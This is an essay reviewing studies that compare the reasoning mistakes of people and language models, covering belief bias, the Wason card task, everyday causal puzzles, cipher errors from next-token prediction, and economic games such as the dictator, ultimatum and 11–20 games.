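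People reason more accurately when the subject matter supports the logical answer than when it conflicts with it, which psychologists call a content effect. In an older experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

The best-known content effect comes from a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break it. The 3 can't break the rule, whatever is on its back. Most people choose the D, but they choose the 3 far more often than the 7. Many more people get the puzzle right when the cards stand for drinkers and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking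 alcohol must be 21 or older. The cards to turn over are then "beer" and "16".

Lampinen and colleagues gave both tasks to people and to five models, all now long out of date, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models couldn't recall the answers. On the syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed, and their main mistake was to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. On the card task, realistic rules helped people and three of the models, and probably the other two. In a third, much easier task, participants had to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, then say whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. People and models nearly always got this right, and the content had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

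Models can share people's content effect without making the same mistakes as often. When people got the card task wrong, they tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, D and 3. The models did this less often, and more often picked the F together with one of the numbers. Some of this difference depends on the scoring method, since another method sometimes brought the models' errors closer to the human ones.

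### Where belief bias could come from

Post-training probably didn't cause the content effects, because the two models with instruction tuning (training on worked examples of following instructions) showed no consistent difference from the base models. That leaves two explanations, and Lampinen and colleagues consider each possible. The models may have copied people's written reasoning mistakes. Or people and models may have converged on the same habit because it is useful to both, since people mostly reason about familiar and believable things and models mostly have to predict believable text.

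The second explanation doesn't require any human mistakes in the training data. A model trained only on text by perfect logicians who write mostly true sentences would still tend to put more probability on "write essays" than on "are professors" after "Therefore some students", because essay-writing students come up more often. If that tendency affected its judgements of validity, the model would show belief bias even with no fallacies in its training data. So belief bias is rather weak evidence for the inheritance hypothesis, even though it is one of the most reliable similarities between people and models.

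Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, has nearly disappeared from the best models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy when belief and logic agreed with when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points, but it was under 2 points in the top models and 46.9 in one of the weaker ones. Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that step-by-step answers frequently had the same bias as direct ones. In one case, the model used the fact that birds aren't cows to decide whether the conclusion followed.

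Researchers can use the card task to examine why a model picks the wrong card. Someone who picks D and 3 may be looking for cases that confirm the rule, or may just be matching the symbols in it. A negative rule, such as "if a card has a D on one side, it does not have a 3 on the other," separates these explanations. Looking for confirmation would now lead to D and 7, while matching would still lead to D and 3, which is the right answer for this rule. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) made this kind of comparison and found that models' preferences mostly fitted matching, as people's do. The exception was reasoning models given descriptive rules, which state how things are rather than what people must do. For some cards, these models consistently preferred the option that did not match.

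Stronger models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but their mistakes may be more human. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 383 computer-generated logic problems. It used a theory on which people treat premises as raising a question and quickly accept whatever seems to answer it. Suppose that either Ann has the keys and the car, or Ben has the map and the tent. Ann has the keys. Does she have the car? We can't tell, because Ben might have the map and the tent while Ann has only the keys, but it is tempting to say yes. When a model ranked higher on a public leaderboard, a larger share of its wrong answers were fallacies the theory predicts.

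A program generated the problems, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data. But a rising share of human-like mistakes doesn't mean a rising number of them. In an invented example, a weak model makes 100 mistakes, 30 of them human-like, and a stronger model makes 50, 25 of them human-like. The share rises from 30% to 50% even though the number falls from 30 to 25. As models improve, the mistakes that don't resemble human ones may simply disappear first.

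### Soup, stew and a stove

Logic puzzles are unusual, and models have read a lot about them. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) instead used small everyday situations. For example, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The 433 problems fall into 11 categories, including temperature changes, moving objects and compass directions. Some ask for the outcome, and others give the outcome and ask for the cause. The researchers gave 142 people 55 problems each and tested 46 models, 42 of them open-weight.

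People got only 71% of the problems right, when guessing would have given 50%. Their mistakes depended on details that shouldn't matter. If Chicago or a painting is north of Ali, it is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. But people averaged 64% on problems about distant places and 58% on those about nearby objects. In a follow-up with matched problems, 79% realised that coffee on the table gets colder when Ali turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% realised the same about stew.

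The models had trouble with many of the same problems as people. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model that scored 61%, matched people best. Across the 22 combinations of category and question type, its results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. Within a category the match was only moderate, and across the follow-up problems, where only the object changed, the correlation was 0.40. Simple text statistics don't fully explain the models' match with people, because their results still predicted human accuracy after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for the frequency of three-word sequences and for how surprising each text was to GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

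The human mistakes weren't just carelessness. Later in the session, a second group of 70 people were again shown the problems they had got wrong. They tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote justifications for them. The models' mistakes are also unlikely to come from recalling published results, because it is hard to think of a paper from which a model could have learned that people treat stew and coffee differently.

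I would call this better evidence of shared errors than belief bias is, but they may not be errors.

 

A reader who learns that the stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may reasonably wonder why the text mentions the stove, and conclude that Ali is heating the stew. In conversation that is usually a good guess. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they ask only which of two answers is more likely. If people and models are both filling in what the writer probably meant, they share a way of reading, not a flaw in causal reasoning. A model could well learn this way of reading from human text.

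### Which parts of the model produce the match

Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's. For each problem they wrote three variants that change the logic, such as by replacing "north" with "south", and three that change only the content, such as by replacing a painting with a mountain. They ran a model on the original problem but replaced one head's activity with its activity on a variant, and measured how far the answer shifted. A head is content-sensitive if activity from the content variants shifts the answer more than activity from the logic variants does, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse is true.

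The researchers found both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. When they switched off the most content-sensitive heads in Gemma 4 12B, its answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across the 15 top models in the study.

This intervention is the right kind of test for shared steps, but removing the content-sensitive heads lowered the models' accuracy as well as their resemblance to people. These heads also tend to sit in earlier layers, so removing them may disrupt much of the later computation. Some of the lost resemblance could therefore come from general damage to the model. Comparing the results with those from removing random heads in the same layers would help to determine whether it does.

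Studdiford and Lupyan point out that people, like models, can solve one version of a problem and fail another. Critics often say that a model which does this is only matching patterns, not reasoning, but by that standard people don't reason either. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that both people and models normally handle everyday problems by matching patterns, which works well because the details usually do matter. They don't deny that people can reason abstractly, since someone who makes the mistake about the painting can step back and see it.

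The argument is effective against a double standard but less so as an account of the human mind, because nobody has switched off the corresponding parts of a person. Many different mechanisms are sensitive to content, and the experiment shows only that one of them produces human-like answers in models. The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026) also goes beyond matching answers, reporting evidence of similar mechanisms from a Brown University study of rule learning, but the same difficulty applies.

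More capable models resemble people less on the everyday problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, compared with 71% for people, and both predicted human accuracy less well than the models that matched people most closely. They avoid mistakes that people make, but the study doesn't show whether they do so by reasoning more abstractly, because it doesn't examine R1's internals and GPT-5.2's are not public.

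### Condemning a judgement one shares

A model may also share an inconsistency with people. Suppose that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that the chance that the man is the doctor is 67%. You learn that the man recently performed surgery. If 30% of doctors perform surgery and 3% of nurses do (invented figures), Bayes' rule gives the chance that he is the doctor as

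0.67 × 0.30 / (0.67 × 0.30 + 0.33 × 0.03) = 0.95

If you learn instead that the woman performed surgery, the chance that she is the doctor is 0.83. In a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues, people's own estimates followed Bayes' rule quite closely. Yet they condemned "Person X" for saying that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both already old by then. Each model first made its own estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant, and later rated Person X's statement about the surgeons on scales from 1 to 7. People's median ratings had been 3 to 4, while GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Claude gave the lowest possible score for fairness every time. In a preliminary study, people's disapproval had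 varied with the profession and was not significant for construction workers, whereas the models judged such statements harshly for every profession.

"Hypocrisy" may not describe the models accurately, though. In the hospital problem, the models' output in at least 99% of trials was that no nurses perform surgery. Replacing 0.03 with 0 in the calculation above gives 100% for both the man and the woman. Person X is therefore wrong on the models' own figures, and a low rating for accuracy is consistent with them. This explanation doesn't apply to people, who allowed that some nurses perform surgery. The models' answers about flight attendants and air traffic control in the pilot problem were similarly categorical.

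The study also does not show where the disapproval comes from. People often condemn sexist remarks in writing, but developers train assistants to object to stereotypes too. Vitali and Banaji did not test base models, so post-training could explain why the ratings were so severe.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

Some of the mistakes models make don't look human. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode a cipher by moving every letter twelve places back in the alphabet. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who made a mistake would probably get a letter or two wrong, and would be unlikely to write a fluent sentence about something else.

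McCoy and colleagues trace the error to autoregression, or predicting the next token. A model trained this way is biased toward probable text even when the task has one correct answer and probability is irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing the order of a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

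For example, suppose the coded letters favour the right answer over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong answer is 100 times as common in ordinary text. A system that combines the two will prefer the wrong answer by 5 to 1. These figures are invented, and a model need not do the calculation explicitly.

The frequency of the task matters too. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. People could show a similar pattern, as they are also better at sums they have practised. McCoy and colleagues describe their tasks as straightforward for people but don't compare the models' scores with human scores, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

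These errors matter for the inheritance hypothesis because the same preference for probable text could also produce belief bias. For example, "some students write essays" is a more probable sentence than "some students are professors", so a model could favor it as a conclusion whether or not it follows from the premises. This preference could therefore explain both a model's humanlike mistakes on syllogisms and its strange mistakes on ciphers, while copying human fallacies would explain only the mistakes on syllogisms.

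Reasoning training reduces the problem but didn't remove it, at least at first. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On most tasks, it did about equally well on common and rare versions until the researchers made them harder. For instance, when all the words in a list began with the same letter, it had more trouble sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. The preference for likely text might affect how the model writes its chain of steps, or which chain it selects. Since o1-preview is from September 2024, its error rates are weak evidence about current models.

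### Thinking aloud

Because comparing answers has limits, some researchers compare the reasoning that people and models put into words. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a step, working backwards from the goal and noticing the limits of one's own knowledge. They collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud while solving problems from a set of 30, and 450 written traces from 15 reasoning models on the same set. GPT-4.1 then marked where each element occurred.

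Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. Adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models. Only two were more common in people: self-awareness and context awareness, which includes attention to circumstances and to other people. One problem was about a friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant talked about why slow replies hurt, while the model Olmo 3 7B analysed the situation from the outside and listed possible diagnoses.

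An earlier version of the paper had only 54 human transcripts. Based on that version, the news site The Decoder reported that people use more abstraction than models. In the larger sample, models used more, scoring 0.79 to people's 0.49 on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

Even the difference in self-awareness may partly reflect how often each group answered correctly. The averages imply that roughly 40% of the human transcripts ended in a correct answer, against 80% of the models' traces. People who are getting a problem wrong often say things like "I'm no good at these", which counts as self-awareness. Among correct answers alone, the models score slightly higher on self-awareness than humans, at 0.87 against 0.82.

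People and models differ most clearly in how their reasoning changes when it goes wrong or when the problem is vague. When people went wrong, their speech became much less coherent. When models went wrong, their traces stayed almost as coherent but contained far less checking of individual steps. On open-ended problems with no definite answer, people checked their reasoning about as much as on well-defined ones and paid more attention to their goals, while models did less of both. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work from training on problems with verifiable answers. If so, at least this habit comes from post-training rather than human text.

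Neither kind of record is a full account of the reasoning. People leave out steps they have practised so often that they no longer notice them, which may be why the models' traces seem to contain more of nearly everything. A later section discusses whether a model's written steps reflect its computation. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* reports that models asked to judge the reliability of news headlines often reached the same verdicts as people, but their justifications drew on patterns in language, while people referred to facts, earlier events or experience.

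### Time and tokens

Another way to compare human and model reasoning is by length instead of content. Researchers at MIT have found that reasoning models write more tokens on problems that take people longer to solve.

Signs of this appeared before reasoning models existed. Lampinen and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how much more probability it gave its first choice than its second. Models were less confident on the syllogisms and size comparisons that people answered slowly, even after the researchers controlled for problem type and whether the answer was right. They found no such relationship on the card task. Studdiford and Lupyan likewise found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces helped predict which everyday problems people would get wrong.

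Almost any method takes longer on harder problems. Multiplying longer numbers takes a person more time and a computer program more operations, even if the program uses a method no person would. A correlation between the time people take and the tokens models use across easy and hard tasks therefore shows that the same tasks are hard for both, but it gives very little evidence about whether they take the same steps.

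Token counts don't reliably track the number of steps a task requires. Decoding a cipher takes the same operation on each letter however likely the message is, yet McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview used more tokens when the message was an unlikely sentence. The model also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it got nearly all of both right. The extra tokens seem to reflect how unfamiliar the text or task was.

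A more telling test would use problems whose relative difficulty depends on the method used. For example, adding column by column takes three carries for both 4,367 + 2,999 and 4,367 + 2,857. But many people will solve the first by adding 3,000 and subtracting 1, which should be faster. If a model also needs fewer tokens for the first sum, that is some evidence that it uses the same shortcut. If it needs the same number for both, it is probably using a different method, even if its token counts match people's times on sums of different lengths.

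## Economic choices: risk, losses, fairness and strategy

The best models increasingly solve syllogisms correctly, but many economic questions have no correct answer. Logic doesn't settle, for example, whether a shop may charge more for shovels after a snowstorm, or how much of $10 to share with a stranger. These questions are useful for testing the inheritance hypothesis because a model that answers them as people do can't have matched people by working out the correct answer.

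### A price rise after a snowstorm

In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked Canadians about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave the question to GPT-4, a 2023 model, and varied the new price ($16, $20, $40 or $100) and the political identity that the prompt assigned to the model (one of six, from socialist to libertarian). They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations.

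With a left-wing identity, GPT-4 called the rise to $20 unfair or very unfair every time. With a conservative or libertarian identity, its ratings were more lenient, although a few conservative answers condemned the rise to $100. Larger rises generally got worse ratings. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same, which would be surprising from a hundred real socialists or libertarians.

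These results agree only loosely with the 82%. Kahneman's participants came from Toronto and Vancouver, and nobody recorded their politics. Horton and colleagues suspect they leaned left, which would fit the results. But since left-wing identities gave 100% and right-wing ones gave less, some mixture of the two could probably produce 82% whatever the participants' politics were.

GPT-4 might have remembered the study, or other text about what socialists and libertarians think of prices. Horton and colleagues ran three checks:

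- They translated the question into ten languages, including Greek, Korean and Arabic.
- They had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods and events, such as a bakery that raises the price of a loaf from $15 to $20 before a holiday.
- They had GPT-4 write ten "adversarial" versions, designed to get different answers from the original.

Each check produced 2,400 answers, scored from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair). In the translated version, for example, the moderate identity averaged 2.35 and the socialist one 1.75. Left-wing identities did not rate the rises as fairer than right-wing ones did in any of the three checks. The translations made the order slightly less clear, since liberals rated the rises as fairer than moderates did, and conservatives rated them about the same as moderates. Higher prices still lowered the ratings, but the effect was small, at 0.004 to 0.009 points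 for each extra dollar, or 0.3 to 0.8 points for going from $16 to $100.

The checks make it unlikely that GPT-4 was just recognising the snow shovel question. They don't test for the other kind of memory, because every version kept the political labels, and GPT-4 can apply what it learned about socialists from its training text to bread as easily as to shovels. It also seems too lenient to let GPT-4 write the questions used to test it. The larger gap is in the human data, which consist of one percentage for one price. To find out whether the model's political pattern is human-like, someone would have to ask people with known politics about all four prices.

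### Status quo, lotteries and a minimum wage

People tend to stick with what is already in place. In a 1988 study by Samuelson and Zeckhauser, participants divided a road-safety budget between cars and highways, and more of them chose a division when the question presented it as the current one. Horton and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model, all from 2023 to early 2025. (Horton advises Anthropic, and all three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose site hosts the simulations.) Each model played 24 characters with different views on road safety, and each of the four possible divisions was presented in turn as the current one.

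All five models favoured the budget division labelled as current. If a model would otherwise choose each division a quarter of the time, the paper's estimates imply that this label raises a division's share to 46% for GPT-4, the most biased model, and to 31% for GPT-4o, the least biased. Without a human estimate in the same units, we can compare only the direction of the effect with that in humans. Preferring the current budget may also be a sensible default, since somebody presumably had a reason for setting it.

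The lottery experiment is harder to explain by recall. People tend to give too much weight to small chances of a gain or loss and too little to large ones, so they gamble on long shots but also buy insurance. This fourfold pattern is a central finding of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice.

In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea tested whether the fourfold pattern depends on risk. For example, ten of 100 boxes might each contain $25. In the lottery version, a participant receives the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, the participant receives the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. People's valuations showed the pattern in both versions, and Oprea concluded that it comes from the difficulty of the problem and not from risk. Critics reply that the participants mistook the mirror version for a lottery.

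Horton and colleagues ran both versions on five models with prizes of $50 and 19 different probabilities. The prompts told the model that it was "very bad at math", average or a mathematical genius, or said nothing about its ability. The two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, gave answers furthest from the expected value. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly gave the expected value, but showed a clear fourfold pattern when told they were bad at math. Results from the two versions nearly always changed in the same way. Horton and colleagues knew of no published finding that would have taught the models to link poor math ability with this pattern. They think the models learned the link from many examples of people facing hard trade-offs.

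That may be right, but a much simpler process would have the same effect. Suppose a model is valuing a chance to win $50 and, unsure of its arithmetic, moves its answer halfway towards $25, the middle of the range. It would value a 10% chance at $15 instead of $5, and a 90% chance at $35 instead of $45. It would then be overvaluing small chances and undervaluing large ones, and the same arithmetic with losses gives the rest of the fourfold pattern. A model could do this without having read any human mistakes. If people do it too, the similarity comes from a shared shortcut rather than from the model learning the pattern from human text.

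The last of these experiments is about hiring. In an earlier field experiment, Horton had found that a minimum wage hardly reduced hiring in an online labour market but shifted it towards more productive workers. In the simulation, 43 models each chose between two candidates for a dishwashing job. One had a year's experience and asked for between $12 and $17 an hour, while the other had none and asked for $13. In half of the scenarios, a minimum wage raised any lower request to $15. This increased the experienced candidate's share of the jobs by 8 percentage points, or by 27 points when the prompt gave the typical wage as $12.

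The models' shift toward experienced candidates under a minimum wage matches the field experiment, but it is weak evidence that they imitate human reasoning, because a perfectly rational employer would also switch. If the experienced candidate asks for $15 an hour and the beginner for $13, experience costs $2 an hour. With a $15 minimum wage, both candidates cost the same, so the experience is free. The models also had to hire somebody, so the simulation couldn't show whether a minimum wage reduces hiring.

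### Human preferences, rational beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models sixteen classic questions, 100 times each. From each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, they took a large advanced model, a smaller model of the same generation and an older one, all dating from 2022 to 2024. Six questions are about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten are about beliefs, such as how likely something is. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most people give) or neither.

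One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 trials, while Llama 3 70B never did.

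The four large models mostly gave human-like answers to the following numbers of preference questions, and rational answers to the following numbers of belief questions:

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

The numbers of human-like preference answers and correct belief answers both tend to rise as models develop. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one preference question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Both trends are statistically significant between generations, but the increase in human-like preferences is not significant between sizes. The size comparison is also unreliable for OpenAI, because Bini and colleagues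 treat GPT-4o as a smaller GPT-4, although it is the newer model and its size is not public.

Neither imitation nor growing rationality alone can explain both trends. Better models still treat the same $1,500 differently depending on how the question describes it, which they should have stopped doing if they were simply becoming more rational. But they have not become better at imitating the mistakes people make about probability, as we would expect if they were just better imitators.

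Bini and colleagues offer a separate guess for each trend: training on human feedback might make preferences more human, and more data and computing power might help a model find the correct probabilities. Another factor is probably that a belief can be wrong in a way that a preference can't. Taking a certain $500 is reasonable, and so is gambling to avoid a loss. The inconsistency shows only when someone compares the two choices, and the prompt told the models to treat them as completely separate. Training that rewards correct answers would therefore improve the beliefs without changing the preferences.

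Recall could also explain both trends, since most of the questions were famous. Textbooks normally explain the right answer when they discuss a famous probability mistake, but report what most people chose when they discuss the two gambles. A model that had absorbed more of these textbooks would get the first kind of question right and give the majority's answer to the second. But it should also show loss aversion, which is one of the most famous findings, and the models disagreed on that question. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer in every trial, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer in 88% of trials. None of the four models gave the human-like answer in any trial of the question about overweighting small probabilities.

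Recall can't help much with a forecasting task that Bini and colleagues adapted, because a computer generates the numbers. Each number depends partly on the previous one:

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here μ is a constant, εₜ is random noise and ρ is the fraction of the last value that persists. If μ is 0, ρ is 0.2 and the last value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. Someone who believes that ρ is 0.6 would forecast 30. People tend to overestimate ρ, especially when it is low. Bini and colleagues showed six models a chart of 40 values and asked for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the same mistake as people, while the forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to correct.

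This supports the finding that larger models have more rational beliefs, but only for forecasts of the next value. When the large models had to forecast five steps ahead, they overestimated persistence, as people do. Telling them the form of the equation also made their short-term forecasts worse, though it had made no difference to people. In another test, adding a summary of prospect theory to the prompt and telling the models to avoid the mistakes it describes reduced rational answers by about 29%.

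### Sharing $10

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. A purely selfish player keeps everything. Many people don't, and in 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function that allows for this:

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the player's own money and y is the other player's. The weight α measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and β how much the player dislikes having more.

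Suppose a player keeps $8 of $10 and gives away $2. The player is $6 ahead, so only β matters. If β is 0.4, the utility is 8 − 0.4 × 6 = 5.6. An even split gives 5, and keeping everything gives 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 6, so this player keeps everything. If β is 1.5, keeping $8 gives 8 − 9 = −1, and the even split is best. The best choice changes at β = 0.5, because each dollar given away lowers the player's payoff by $1 and narrows the gap by $2.

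Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, estimated these weights for ten open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of Mistral, Phi 4, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 4. In their version of the game, the first player keeps the whole sum if the other player refuses the offer, so a refusal is no threat. Most of the models still offered about half. The estimated dislike of being ahead was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the models and about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. They could not estimate a weight for Gemma 3 because its offers never varied from zero. The human averages they cite from a meta-analysis are roughly 0.4 and 0.5 for the two weights.

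The models seem more averse to inequality than people, but we can't say by how much. Any inequality weight β above 0.5 predicts an even split, so players with weights of 0.6 and 3 would both choose it. The estimates distinguish between such players mainly by how rarely they deviate from an even split, and a model's choices vary less than those of a group of people.

The preference for equal shares also depended on how the researchers presented the game. Mistral Small 3.1 offered around 44% when it played the first player itself, but recommended an offer of about 1% when it advised that player. Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to a buyer at a discount, but will get the full price if the buyer refuses. The payoffs are the same as in the dictator game, but the offers moved towards zero.

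Cook and colleagues think the disguise works partly because the models no longer recognise the game. Without it, the models' explanations often referred to academic research. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40%, for instance, was that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That is a reason to be generous only if a refusal would hurt the player making the offer, and in this game it wouldn't. The explanation seems to draw on research about a different game.

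The shift towards self-interest under the disguise doesn't prove that the models' fairness was only recall, because the disguise also removes the person a player might want to treat fairly. People share less when they feel socially distant from the other player, and few human traders would give a buyer a discount for nothing. Until someone tests people on the currency version, we can't count the shift as a difference between them and the models.

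In another experiment, Cook and colleagues measured the difference between a model's internal activity when a prompt called it rational and when the prompt called it fair. When they added this difference to the model's activity during the ordinary dictator game, its offers moved towards zero, and when they subtracted it, the offers moved towards half. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 shared. These models evidently contain both ways of playing, so it may be a mistake to look for a single inherited attitude to fairness.

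The models' choices made less sense in a job-search task. An unemployed worker receives a daily benefit and each day can either accept a permanent job at a stated wage or wait for another offer. The prompt set the goal of earning as much as possible, which makes it always a mistake to accept a job that pays less than the benefit, but nearly all the models sometimes accepted one.

Horton and colleagues found similar disagreement in dictator games from a well-known study by Charness and Rabin. In one game, 52% of people chose 400 points for each player over an uneven division with a larger total. Without an assigned character, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to maximise the total, and Llama 3 70B tended to be selfish. Charness and Rabin's study was almost certainly in the models' training data, so training on a result doesn't ensure that a model reproduces it. The fit improved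 when the researchers assigned the models a mixture of selfish, efficient and fair characters, chosen to match the human results. In a second set of games, the mixture roughly halved the mean squared error, from 0.182 to 0.094. That makes the models more useful for simulation, but the human pattern came from the mixture, not the models.

### When the other player can refuse

In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) to GPT-5.1 (late 2025). It copied an experiment from Northeast India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages, and added a stake of 200,000 rupees.

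People offered 19% on average. The models' averages were:

| Model | Average offer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% |

The human figure is unusually low. In most ultimatum experiments people offer around 40%, but here the instructions explained that the smallest possible offer would earn the proposer the most if the other player cared only about money. The models received the same explanation. GPT-5.1's offers are close to what people normally offer, but far from what people offered after reading these instructions.

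Claude Opus 4.1's average offer almost exactly matched the human average. As the stakes rose, however, people offered a steadily smaller share, while Claude's offers went up and down. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers declined steadily, but they were very small. Most models became less generous when told in the prompt that the player already owned 493 rupees, although prior earnings had no significant effect on people's offers.

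A player who fears rejection should offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, and people typically do. Five of the ten models did too: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five offered more in the dictator game, which neither typical human behavior nor self-interest explains.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote in one reasoning trace that proposers in many experiments offer 30% to 40%, and that a low offer might insult the other player. Its most common offer was still one rupee, so in this case describing what people do did not lead the model to do the same.

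### How far ahead players think

In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20. The obvious request is 20, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and receive 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each step down counts as one more level of reasoning, so the game measures how many levels a player uses.

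In *General Social Agents* (2025), Manning and Horton point out that the game has no equilibrium in which both players make a fixed choice. Undercutting continues down to 11, and the best reply to 11 is to go back to 20. In equilibrium, the players have to choose at random. Every number they use must then earn the same on average, and since asking for 20 always earns 20, that amount is 20. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus a bonus of 20 whenever the other player asks for 20:

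19 + 20 × P(20) = 20, so P(20) = 0.05

In the same way, the probability of 19 is 0.10, of 18 0.15, of 17 0.20 and of 16 0.25. The remaining 0.25 goes to 15. A player in equilibrium would ask for 19 or 20 only 15% of the time.

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, play this game 1,000 times each in early 2024. People typically ask for 17. GPT-3.5's requests covered the whole range, but those of the other advanced models were mostly 19 or 20, which matches neither human behavior nor equilibrium play.

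Some of the models got the rules wrong. The two Claude models sometimes treated the bonus as going to the player who asked for one shekel more. Claude 3 Opus also gave fairness to the other player as a reason for choosing a high number. GPT-4 gave loss aversion as its reason for choosing 19, but it made the same choice in a version where the possible loss was fixed. Asking models to think step by step, or giving them demographic profiles, didn't make their answers human-like. Only a GPT-4o that Gao and colleagues had trained on the published human answers produced a distribution they couldn't distinguish from the human one. They don't know whether that would carry over to another game.

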